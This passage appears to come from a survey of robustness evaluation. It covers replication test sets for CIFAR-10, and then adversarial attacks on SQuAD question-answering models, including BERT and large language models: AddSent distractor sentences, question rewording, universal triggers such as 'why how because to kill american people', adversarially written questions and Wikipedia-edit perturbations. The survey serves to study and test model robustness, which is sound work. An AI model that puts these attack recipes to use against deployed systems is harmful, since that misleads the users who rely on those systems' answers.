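
The order hardly changed. The best model stayed first, and no model moved by more than four places. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.62\times\text{old accuracy}-65.5$$

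At 93% on the old test set, the formula gives 85%.

In 2020, Lu, Nott and colleagues published a second set, CIFAR 10.2, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images from the same source but chosen by different people. According to *Deephys* (2023), accuracy on this set is about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10, and the set contains many mislabelled and difficult images. Bad labels may explain part of the drop.

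### Overuse or harder images

Two problems could cause such a drop. Developers may have chosen designs that happen to suit the 10,000 old test images, in which case the old scores are too high. Or the new images may differ slightly from the old ones, in which case the old scores are correct but apply only to images very similar to those in CIFAR-10.

Each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.6 points on the new one. If overuse were the cause, the most recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues also retrained three models after reshuffling the original training and test images. Accuracy on images previously used only for training was about the same as on the official test set. Developers had not selected their models by accuracy on those images, so this result is also evidence against overuse.

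*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Developers can try many more designs on CIFAR-10 because training takes little compute, so if overuse of the test set were the cause, the drop should have been larger there. For most models, the drop on ImageNet was at least as large, and the paper attributes both drops to the new images being slightly harder.

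The reason the new images were harder is less clear. Recht and colleagues retrained one network with half of the new images added, and its accuracy on the other half rose only from 84.9% to between 85.1% and 85.4%. They took this as evidence against a large distribution shift, though 1,010 images are a small addition to 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) suggests that the replication was statistically biased. The replication's creators tried to match how often human annotators accept an image as an example of its class, and the remaining differences may have caused the accuracy drop.

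In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) classified CIFAR-10 images with networks trained only on ImageNet. These networks also did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on the original test set, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from networks learning features specific to CIFAR-10, and the rest from the new images being harder. People are about equally accurate on the old and new images, so the new ones are harder mainly for networks.

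### Duplicates and wrong labels

Recht and colleagues also found that about 800 of the old test set's 10,000 images are near-duplicates of training images, showing the same object in the same pose. In 2020, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler put the share at 3.3%, probably because they defined duplicates more narrowly.

Duplicates have little effect on accuracy on clean test images. A model with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. If it gets all 800 near-duplicates right, its accuracy on the other 9,200 images is 98.9%. With 330 duplicates, it would be 98.97%.

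Duplicates could inflate robust accuracy more, because robust networks do much better on their training images than on test images. Amini and colleagues measured a network with robust accuracy of 93.4% on training images and 73.9% on test images. If it resisted attacks on near-duplicates, which make up 8% of the test set, as often as on training images, its accuracy on the other 92% would be (73.9 − 0.08 × 93.4) / 0.92 = 72.2%. Duplicates would then add 1.7 points to the score, more than some of the gains on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

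Wrong labels are rarer. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels and paid people to check them. They confirmed 54 errors in the CIFAR-10 test set (0.54%) and 15 in MNIST (0.15%). Both counts are minimums, since nobody checked the labels the program did not flag.

These label errors matter most when measured accuracy is near 99%. The true accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with 100 apparent errors could be as low as 98.5% (154 real errors) if it matched all 54 wrong labels, or as high as 99.5% (46 real errors) if it gave the true class for all 54 mislabelled images. For MNIST, the same calculation gives a range of 98.85% to 99.15%. A difference of 0.3 points between two CIFAR-10 models is 30 images, fewer than the number of known label errors.

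### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Miller and colleagues tested how far the regular pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models ranging from nearest-neighbour search to large neural networks. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function also used in randomised smoothing, to spread out scores close to 100%. For 1,060 models, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2. Longer training or more CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the same line. Others had found similar lines with new test sets for MNIST and SQuAD.

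A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each image is a class pattern plus normal noise, and that new images have a pattern weaker by a factor α and noise stronger by a factor γ. For a linear classifier with two classes,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

With α/γ = 0.7, an old accuracy of 95% corresponds to 1.64 on the normal scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, or a new accuracy of 87.5%. The relationship also holds if the pattern moves in a random direction, since in high dimensions this hardly affects any particular classifier. But if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the direction, the relationship no longer holds, and models with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in robust accuracy.

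The line can also fit poorly when no attacker is involved. It explained only 44% of the variation on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, but 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs. For unknown reasons, the line fitted every corruption better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data.

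### From artificial damage to real photographs

Scores on CIFAR-10-C are already high. In 2021, James Diffenderfer and others reached about 92.8% with a group of compressed networks, compared with 88.9% for the AugMix network that Mintun and colleagues tested. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that data augmentation is still a dominant approach and that features that withstand noise and fog become scarcer in a network's deeper layers.

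It is doubtful that these gains help with real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined 196 ImageNet models under 211 test conditions and found little to no transfer of robustness from artificial changes to natural ones. Such comparisons must account for clean accuracy, because more accurate models usually do better on new photographs. In this sense, a method makes a model more robust only if the model then does better on new photographs than is typical for its clean accuracy.

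Another group, led by Dan Hendrycks, reached a conflicting conclusion with different photographs and corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups may be right. If gains carry over only to similar changes, augmentation that imitates blur should help with blurred photographs from a real camera, but not with objects seen from an unfamiliar angle. Mintun and colleagues did not test this on real photographs.

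## Sentences added to SQuAD and questions reworded

Researchers usually test the robustness of SQuAD models by adding text to the paragraph or rewording the question. Jia and Liang started this work in 2017 by adding a misleading sentence, or distractor, to each paragraph. They wanted to test how well models understand language, not to imitate a real attacker.

### Building a distractor

Their main method is called AddSent. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

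1. Alter the question, so that a sentence made from it cannot contradict the correct answer. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang fixed one fake answer in advance for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
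3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.
5. Append an approved sentence to the paragraph. The program tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

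If no version passes, the paragraph stays unchanged. In one successful case, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answered "John Elway". After the program added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question to lower the model's expected F1 score. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probability for every possible answer. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

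Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, a public set of questions held out from training. They developed the attacks on four models, two versions each of Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and then tried the two attacks that add grammatical sentences on twelve more. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Test | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
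| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

AddAny lowered scores the most, but mainly for the model it targeted. Word sequences found for the single Match-LSTM model cut that model's score to 7.6, while the single BiDAF model still scored 57.1 on them. On AddSent sentences chosen for the same Match-LSTM model, BiDAF scored 40.3, not far above its 34.3 on sentences chosen for BiDAF itself. AddSent therefore seems to exploit a weakness that the models share, while AddAny relies more on weaknesses specific to each model.

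### Whether the answer stayed the same

The 13 points people lost on AddSent may partly reflect careless mistakes rather than being misled by the added sentences, because AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a paragraph. If each group of workers had an independent 93% chance of being right, all five groups would be right only 70% of the time, even on unaltered paragraphs. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost 28.8.

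When one of the four main models got a question wrong only after the attack, it took its answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the distractors that had made the BiDAF ensemble answer incorrectly. One could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and seven had minor grammar mistakes. They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny examples, which are gibberish. The added sentences therefore almost never changed the correct answer, and this is better documented than for most later text attacks.

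### Matching words near a phrase of the right type

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) had already described a shortcut that would make models vulnerable to such sentences. A model can look for phrases of the type the question asks for, such as dates for a "when" question, and choose the one with the most question words nearby. The paper gives the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The paragraph lists several buildings with dates, and the correct dates, 1688–1692, come right after the church's name. A reader can find them without understanding how the list relates to the rest of the paragraph.

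Weissenborn and colleagues used this shortcut to guide the design of a simple network, FastQA. Marking which words in the paragraph also occurred in the question raised the F1 score of a basic version from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished network reached 77.1 on the test set, almost the same as BiDAF's 77.3. In a sample of its answers that they checked by hand, the shortcut accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes. A model that used only the shortcut would get many of the same questions right, although the check does not prove that FastQA used it each time.

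AddSent defeats this shortcut because the distractor contains a phrase of the right type surrounded by words from the question. The models' successes fit this explanation. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions, probably because changing one word in a short question leaves the distractor with few words in common with it.

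*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 AddSent examples with a method that estimates how much each question word contributed to a model's answer. Distractors tended to mislead the model if they changed an important word that had little influence on its answer. For example, "Super" had little influence in a question about whom Kubiak replaced after a Super Bowl. Distractors failed if they left out a word the model relied on heavily.

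### How much of SQuAD needs full reading

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how often the shortcut could work. For 76.3% of SQuAD development questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 score was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. When given only the first four words of each question, BiDAF still scored 44.6, compared with 77.2 for full questions.

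They ran the same analysis on paragraphs with AddSent distractors. Where the answer was in the most similar sentence, BiDAF scored 58.2 on the whole paragraph and 81.1 when they deleted all the other sentences. On ordinary SQuAD, the same deletion raised the score only from 80.6 to 82.8. BiDAF could evidently find the answer in the right sentence, but it made more errors when the rest of the altered paragraph was present.

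*Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) found that one sentence was enough to answer 92% of the answerable questions it examined. On paragraphs with distracting sentences added, a system that first selects the few sentences it needs did up to 13% better than the previous best model.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, judged SQuAD more favourably. They tested whether models needed both the question and the passage. A leading model's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 when they replaced the real questions with random ones, and to 4.0 when they replaced the passage with random words and possible answers mixed together. On several other reading datasets, models did surprisingly well with half of the input missing, and Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" by comparison.

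These findings are compatible. A model using the shortcut needs the question to determine which type of phrase and which words to look for, and the passage to find them. Removing either one prevents both the shortcut and careful reading. Kaushik and Lipton's test therefore shows that a model must use both parts of a SQuAD item, but not that it must understand how they fit together.

### Training on distractors

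Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy, which is to train the model on paragraphs with distractors. They retrained BiDAF on the uncorrected sentences from step 3, because paying people to edit one for every training question would have cost too much. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary paragraphs hardly changed. They then moved the distractor to the beginning of the test paragraphs and used different fake answers, for example "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model's score fell to 39.2, while the original model scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few fake answers it had seen in training.

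In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove both clues. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position and picks the fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the right type. They retrained a stronger version of BiDAF with distractors in a fifth of the training examples. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | No distractor | Distractor at the end | At the start | At a random position | At the start, new fake answers |
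|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Most of the benefit came from varying the position of the distractors. When their position varied but the fake answers came from the fixed list, the model still scored 73.7 on the test with new fake answers.

Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which words in the question and the paragraph were synonyms or antonyms. Together with the varied training, this raised the AddSent score to 78.9. Of the remaining mistakes, 64% were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor, and the distractor caused a third. A few of these distractors were malformed and did answer the question, so the model's answers there were not really wrong.

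All four distractor tests still use sentences built in the same way, so a score of 77 shows resistance to AddSent sentences in any position, not to misleading text in general. Random placement can also put a sentence in the middle of a paragraph, where, as Jia and Liang had pointed out, it can change what a later "he" or "it" refers to, and so perhaps the right answer.

Adversarial training, the standard defence for images, has done less for SQuAD. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) used the gradient to perturb the numbers that represent words inside a model. Its model had the best AddSent and AddOneSent scores in the comparison, but mainly because it was better at SQuAD in general. A model that used a dictionary database lost the fewest points to distractors. Training a model to resist small numerical changes evidently doesn't teach it to tell apart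 two sentences that share most of their words.

### Rewording the question

Other researchers left the paragraph alone and reworded the question. This tests for the opposite fault, also known from image models, of reacting to a difference that doesn't matter.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for simple replacement rules that make models fail. Their program rewords questions by translating them into Portuguese or French and back, and finds the rewordings that change the model's answer. It then turns these changes into general rules and keeps the ones that cause many errors. For example, BiDAF correctly answered "1,230 km" to "How long is the Rhine?", but answered "more than 1,050,000" when a second question mark was added. Doubling the question mark made 202 correct answers (3%) wrong, and contracting phrases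 such as "What is" to "What's" made 70 (1%) wrong.

These effects are far smaller than those of distractors, but ordinary users do type extra question marks. The counts may slightly overstate the harm, because some of the new answers are partly right. For example, replacing "What has" with "What's" changed one answer from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct", which would still earn an F1 score of 57.

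Adding a second question mark clearly doesn't change a question's meaning, but other rewording rules can. For example, "What" can become "Which" in "What color is it?" but not in "What is he doing?" Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers judge sample rewordings, used the judgements to set a similarity threshold, and kept rules that should preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time. Their studies with human participants covered answering questions about pictures and classifying the tone of film reviews, but not SQuAD.

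In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) used a program to reword SQuAD questions slightly, for example from "incompatible with" to "inconsistent with". Two crowdworkers rated 3,000 of the results, and a rewording could enter the test set only if both agreed that it meant the same as the original. After duplicates were removed, 1,062 questions remained. No model influenced the choice. Gan and Ng also wrote 56 harder questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that *Doctor Who* has "been televised since 1963" and that filming in high definition began in 2009. A model answered "2009" when asked in what year the series began being shown in HDTV, but "1963" when asked since what year it had "been televised in HDTV".

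| Model | Original questions (1,062) | Slightly reworded | Original questions (56) | Reworded to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

Slight rewording lowered each model's F1 score by only two to three points. Rewording with misleading words lowered it by 26 to 43 points, which suggests that the models depend far more on matching words than on any particular phrasing. The second result is less certain because it comes from only 56 questions, and the drop in BERT's exact-match score is equivalent to 14 of them. Gan and Ng also judged for themselves that these questions kept their meaning, and they describe no independent check like the one for the larger set.

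BERT, a language model from 2018 that Gan and Ng describe as better than people on SQuAD, was more robust than the two older systems but far from immune. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) trained BERT on five question-answering datasets, and none of them fully prepared it for filler words or negation in questions. Larger language models have since replaced it, and they too still make mistakes on some edited SQuAD paragraphs, according to Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*

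A defence can also help with one kind of change more than another. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) raised BERT's F1 score by 4.1 points on AddSent and 4.2 on Gan and Ng's misleading questions, but by only 1.0 on the slightly reworded ones. There are only 56 misleading questions, so a gain of 4.2 points is equivalent to little more than two questions.

### One phrase for many questions

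AddSent needs a new sentence for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Eric Wallace and colleagues looked for a single phrase, which they call a trigger, that works on many inputs. The search needs full access to a model. It computes how replacing each word in the phrase would change the loss, swaps in a better word, and repeats this over many examples. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that longer triggers are usually nonsense because the search updates the words separately.

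For SQuAD, the attacker first chooses a wrong answer for the model to give. With one trigger, "why how because to kill american people", the model answered "to kill american people" to 72% of the "why" questions. One of these was "Why did he walk?", to which it had previously answered "exercise".

The trigger phrase is very unlikely to change the right answer, since it states no fact about the paragraph's subject. But a person would notice it at once, so the attack is realistic only where nobody reads the text before it reaches the model. The attack also supports the shortcut explanation, since the trigger consists of question words next to a phrase that sounds like a reason.

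### Questions written to defeat a model

For *Beat the AI* (2020), Max Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write new questions about SQuAD paragraphs to mislead a model, which tried to answer them as the workers wrote. The worker highlighted the correct answer, and a question counted as a success if the model's answer had an F1 score below 40 against it. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions, with 12,000 each written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT).

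These questions are new, so there is no original answer to preserve. A model may get a question wrong because the question is ambiguous or because the worker highlighted the wrong phrase. The model's failure alone doesn't show whether the question is flawed or difficult, so other people have to answer it as well.

The choice of model also shapes the dataset, because workers keep only questions that the model gets wrong. RoBERTa's low score on questions written against RoBERTa is therefore partly a result of how those questions were selected. It is fairer to train one model on questions written against another. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions it could not answer after training on SQuAD. When trained instead on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 39.9 on this test, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached when trained on questions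 written against RoBERTa. Evidently, what it learned from the BiDAF questions was not specific to BiDAF.

### What comes from the format

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has its answer in the paragraph, so a model must always pick a phrase, even when the text is unclear or two sentences seem to disagree. If the paragraph has only one phrase of the right type, a model can find the answer by type alone until someone adds another such phrase. Sugawara and colleagues found a single candidate phrase in 7 of 30 easy SQuAD questions that they examined by hand, but in only 2 of 30 from paragraphs with AddSent sentences. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from adding a second candidate where there was only one.

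SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so models can abstain. Attackers can therefore also try to make a model abstain when there is an answer. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) describes an attack that attempts this by adding a near-copy of the question with "not" before its first adjective.

SQuAD paragraphs average about five sentences, so one more is a large addition, and its fixed place at the end made it easy for retrained models to recognize. Triggers on SQuAD have to contain the false answer, because the model can only return words from the paragraph. In a task such as judging whether a review is positive, one added word can be enough to change the model's prediction, and it does not have to name the wrong label.

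Irrelevant sentences also distract models on datasets other than SQuAD. NewsQA contains questions about news articles of about 30 sentences each. Sugawara and colleagues took the questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and deleted the rest of the article. This raised BiDAF's score from 59.7 to 70.9, even though the deleted sentences came from the original articles and had not been added to mislead it. Models can also be sensitive to wording in tasks without a passage. Ribeiro and colleagues found that using contractions such as "Who's" made 3.3% of a model's correct answers to questions about pictures wrong, and that replacing "movie" with "film" did the same to 2% of another model's correct judgements of film reviews.

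## SQuAD with real revisions, new passages and language models

Jia and Liang's distractors and most of the reworded questions were made to see whether a model would fail. Wikipedia passages also change through volunteers' ordinary edits. Wu and colleagues used these edits as perturbations by replacing SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history while keeping the questions and answers.

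### Passages as editors changed them

Their program builds the test set in four steps:

1. Collect every revision of each Wikipedia article in a dataset's development set and remove the formatting.
2. Compare each revision with the one before it. Where an editor changed a paragraph, keep both versions if each has more than 500 characters.
3. Find the dataset's passages among the earlier versions and take the later version as the perturbed passage. If a passage turns up several times, pick one case at random.
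4. Keep the pair only if, for at least one question, all the reference answers still occur in the later version. For an unanswerable question, the plausible wrong answers must still occur.

Models then answer the same questions on both versions. The last step only checks that the words of the answer still appear in the passage. If an editor kept those words but changed what the passage says about them, the stored answer may be wrong, so people have to check a sample.

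The method works only for passages from Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues applied it to nine datasets: SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, the three parts of AdversarialQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs) and the English part of TyDi QA.

They tested 42 models. Sixteen were BERT and related models, which they trained on SQuAD. Four were different sizes of Flan-T5, which Google trained to follow instructions. The other 22 were large language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and many smaller open models. These 22 received only an instruction, the passage and the question.

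The F1 scores of the sixteen models trained on SQuAD fell very little. The relative drop ranged from 0.21% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and from 1.42% to 3.06% on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, but ten models did slightly better on the unanswerable questions. This would happen if edited passages made models abstain a little more often, which lowers scores on answerable questions and raises them on unanswerable ones.

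### Which edits cause errors

To find out what caused the errors, Wu and colleagues took 384 questions from SQuAD 2.0 that at least one of the sixteen models got right on the original passage and wrong on the edited one. They compared these with 384 questions that all sixteen got right both times. Annotators sorted the edits into eight types, such as copy editing, added content, simplification and vandalism.

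The mix of edit types was about the same in both groups. Well-meant improvements often caused errors, and vandalism sometimes helped a model. The size of the edit hardly mattered either. The groups differed most clearly in where the edit fell. Among answerable questions, the edit left the sentence with the answer untouched in 34.5% of the cases that caused an error and 71.5% of the harmless ones.

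An edit elsewhere in a passage can still mislead a model. One SQuAD passage lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question is which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them (Jon Corzine). Another version has nine more names, including two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B answered correctly on the first version but named one of those two officers on the second. This ordinary edit misled them in much the same way as an AddSent distractor would.

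Two people then answered the questions from 210 of the edited passages that had caused errors, and a third settled disagreements. They could still find the right answer in 86% of the passages. The other 14%, about 29 passages, may have become unclear or changed their meaning, so a model's error on them is only weak evidence against the model. Because the performance losses on SQuAD were so small, even a few such passages could account for a noticeable part of them.

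### Average losses and selected failures

Wu and colleagues also built a set of hard questions from each version of SQuAD by searching for questions on which the sixteen models failed after an edit. The first set has 234 questions and the second has 442. Language models' scores fell far more on these sets than on the full set. The table shows relative changes in score for the models with results on both versions of both datasets.

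| Model | SQuAD 1.1, all items | SQuAD 1.1, hard items | SQuAD 2.0, all items | SQuAD 2.0, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | −0.98% | −11.05% | −1.37% | −12.79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% | −0.92% | −7.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% | +0.39% | −9.59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −12.11% | −0.37% | −10.29% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.20% | −1.28% | −6.58% |
| Falcon 7B | −0.88% | −6.40% | −5.38% | −28.28% |

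GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set, a loss of 17 questions out of 234. The study gives only results on hard items for this model.

The hard items show that newer models share some of the older models' weaknesses, but overstate the average loss. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right on the original passages, and that after the edits it gets 20 of those wrong and 11 others right. Its score falls by 9 out of 900, or 1%. If researchers keep only 100 questions that older models got wrong after the edits, and these include 90 that the model originally got right, 12 of its 20 losses and none of its 11 gains, its score falls by 12 out of 90, or 13%. The drop is larger because the selection removed most of the questions that the edits did not affect and all of those where they helped.

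The search also selected which version of a passage to treat as the original, based on which direction made more of the sixteen models fail, so an older version could be the "edited" one. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it poorly estimates how models perform when an article changes.

On the seven other datasets, Wu and colleagues used the ordinary method without this search, and thirteen language models still lost more performance than on SQuAD. The average loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA, 8.6% on TyDi QA, between 11.0% and 12.7% on the three parts of AdversarialQA, and 22.2% on DROP. The AdversarialQA result is the most informative because its questions are about SQuAD paragraphs. Real edits seem to lower performance more when the question is harder. However, the human check covered only SQuAD 2.0. An answer in DROP can depend on several numbers in the passage,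 so an edit to one of them may change the right answer.

Wu and colleagues retrained six of the older models with 22,033 extra questions on edited passages, which helped somewhat. On the hard items from SQuAD 1.1, the F1 score of DeBERTa, the strongest of the six, rose from 78.5 to 81.5 on edited passages and fell from 92.5 to 91.8 on the originals. Two of the other five got worse on the edited passages. Training on artificial changes, such as swapped letters or deleted words, sometimes helped more than training on real edits.

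### New passages from four sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, collected four new test sets of passages that are not in SQuAD, much as some of them had collected new images for CIFAR-10.1. One set uses other Wikipedia articles from 2016, and the rest use *New York Times* articles, posts from the discussion site Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

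They kept almost everything else the same, using the original code, instructions and hourly pay (adjusted for inflation) and choosing passages of the same length as SQuAD's. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard exactly as submitted. For comparison, members of the research team practised on 500 SQuAD questions each and answered about 1,000 questions from every test set.

| New test set | Questions | Average F1 loss, models | F1 loss, people | Variation explained by SQuAD score |
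|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 99% |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 90% |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 89% |

Models scored only slightly lower on new Wikipedia passages, which is evidence that years of leaderboard competition had not made SQuAD scores misleading for text of the same kind. On Reddit and Amazon text, model scores fell much more than human scores, so the drop cannot be explained simply by the new questions being harder for everyone.

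Miller and colleagues could not explain most of the loss. They calculated how far scores should fall given the different mix of answer types in each test set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9 points, and differences in the kind of reasoning required predicted almost nothing.

The models mostly kept their SQuAD ranking on the new test sets. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, also came first on the new Wikipedia passages and fifth on Amazon. A standard version of BERT was eighth on both SQuAD and Amazon, and BiDAF stayed near the bottom. However, XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points on the *New York Times*, where BERT lost only about 2, although a closely related model to XLNet did not have this problem. The gaps between models widened on unfamiliar text. Each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.36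 extra points on Amazon, where BiDAF lost 21.0 points and the second-best model lost 9.2.

Scores on ordinary SQuAD predicted performance under attack less well, explaining about 73% of the variation when Miller and colleagues ran the same models on AddSent. A developer can therefore choose a model for new kinds of text largely by its SQuAD score, but needs a separate test of how well it handles distractors.

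### Models with little or no SQuAD training

The leaderboard models had all been trained on SQuAD. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) included models given few or no SQuAD examples. They tested over 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. The 15 included the four new test sets, as well as datasets based on exam questions, film plots and medical articles.

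Among models fully trained on SQuAD, the SQuAD score again predicted the average score on other test sets. The type and size of the network made little difference, and neither did two training methods meant to improve robustness, one of which was FreeLB, a form of adversarial training.

Language models did better than this trend when they received only instructions or a few solved examples in the prompt. At a given SQuAD score, they scored higher on the other datasets than fully trained models did. This advantage shrank as GPT-type models trained on more SQuAD examples, from 16 to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model too specialised.

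The more robust models were not more accurate, however. The best fully trained model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best language model working from examples in its prompt, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets. The language model's score dropped less because it started lower. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with web search results, only the larger language models kept their robustness advantage.

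### Answers the model may have seen before

When a language model is tested on SQuAD, its training data may already include the dataset, because such models learn from huge collections of web text. This problem hardly affected the 2017 experiments. SQuAD's development set has been public for years, along with the answers, and robustness researchers nearly always use it because the official test set is secret.

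*Infini-gram mini*, a 2025 paper on searching web-scale text, found that test questions get into training data because some benchmarks use material already online, quizzes and other datasets copy benchmark questions, and papers and blogs print them as examples. Most of the contaminated items it found contained both the question and the answer. Contamination is difficult to check for even when the training data are open, because a search for exact text misses reworded copies, as *BenchMarker* (2026) points out. *BenchMarker* instead searches the web for similar questions and assumes that anything online is probably in some model's training data.

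Wu and colleagues name contamination as a limitation of their language-model results. It could bias the measured loss in either direction. A model that has memorized the answer "Jon Corzine" may give it regardless of the passage, which makes the model look robust to edits. Memorizing the original passage may instead inflate the model's score on that version only, which makes the edit look more harmful than it was.

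Miller and colleagues found a simple case of the same problem in three leaderboard models. The developers had trained these models on SQuAD's public development set, and the models did much better on it than their scores on the secret test set would suggest. Comparing scores on the two sets could also expose memorised answers in a language model, provided that the test questions have stayed secret. Testing the model without the passage would be a weaker check, because a model trained on Wikipedia can answer many SQuAD questions even if it was never trained on the dataset.

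### One answer under two scoring rules

BERT-type models answer by selecting a span of the passage, but language models write free text. Given the edited passage, Falcon 40B answered a question about the Goldman Sachs CEO with a full sentence about someone else, despite being prompted for the shortest possible answer. Wu and colleagues therefore scored language models by inclusion match, which counts an answer as right if it contains a reference answer, and kept F1 for the older models and Flan-T5.

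Suppose that the only reference answer is "Jon Corzine" and a model writes "Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs, is also an alumnus of the University of Chicago." Without "a", "an" and "the", the answer has 14 words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/14 and recall is 2/2, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{2}{14}\times 1}{\frac{2}{14}+1}=0.25$$

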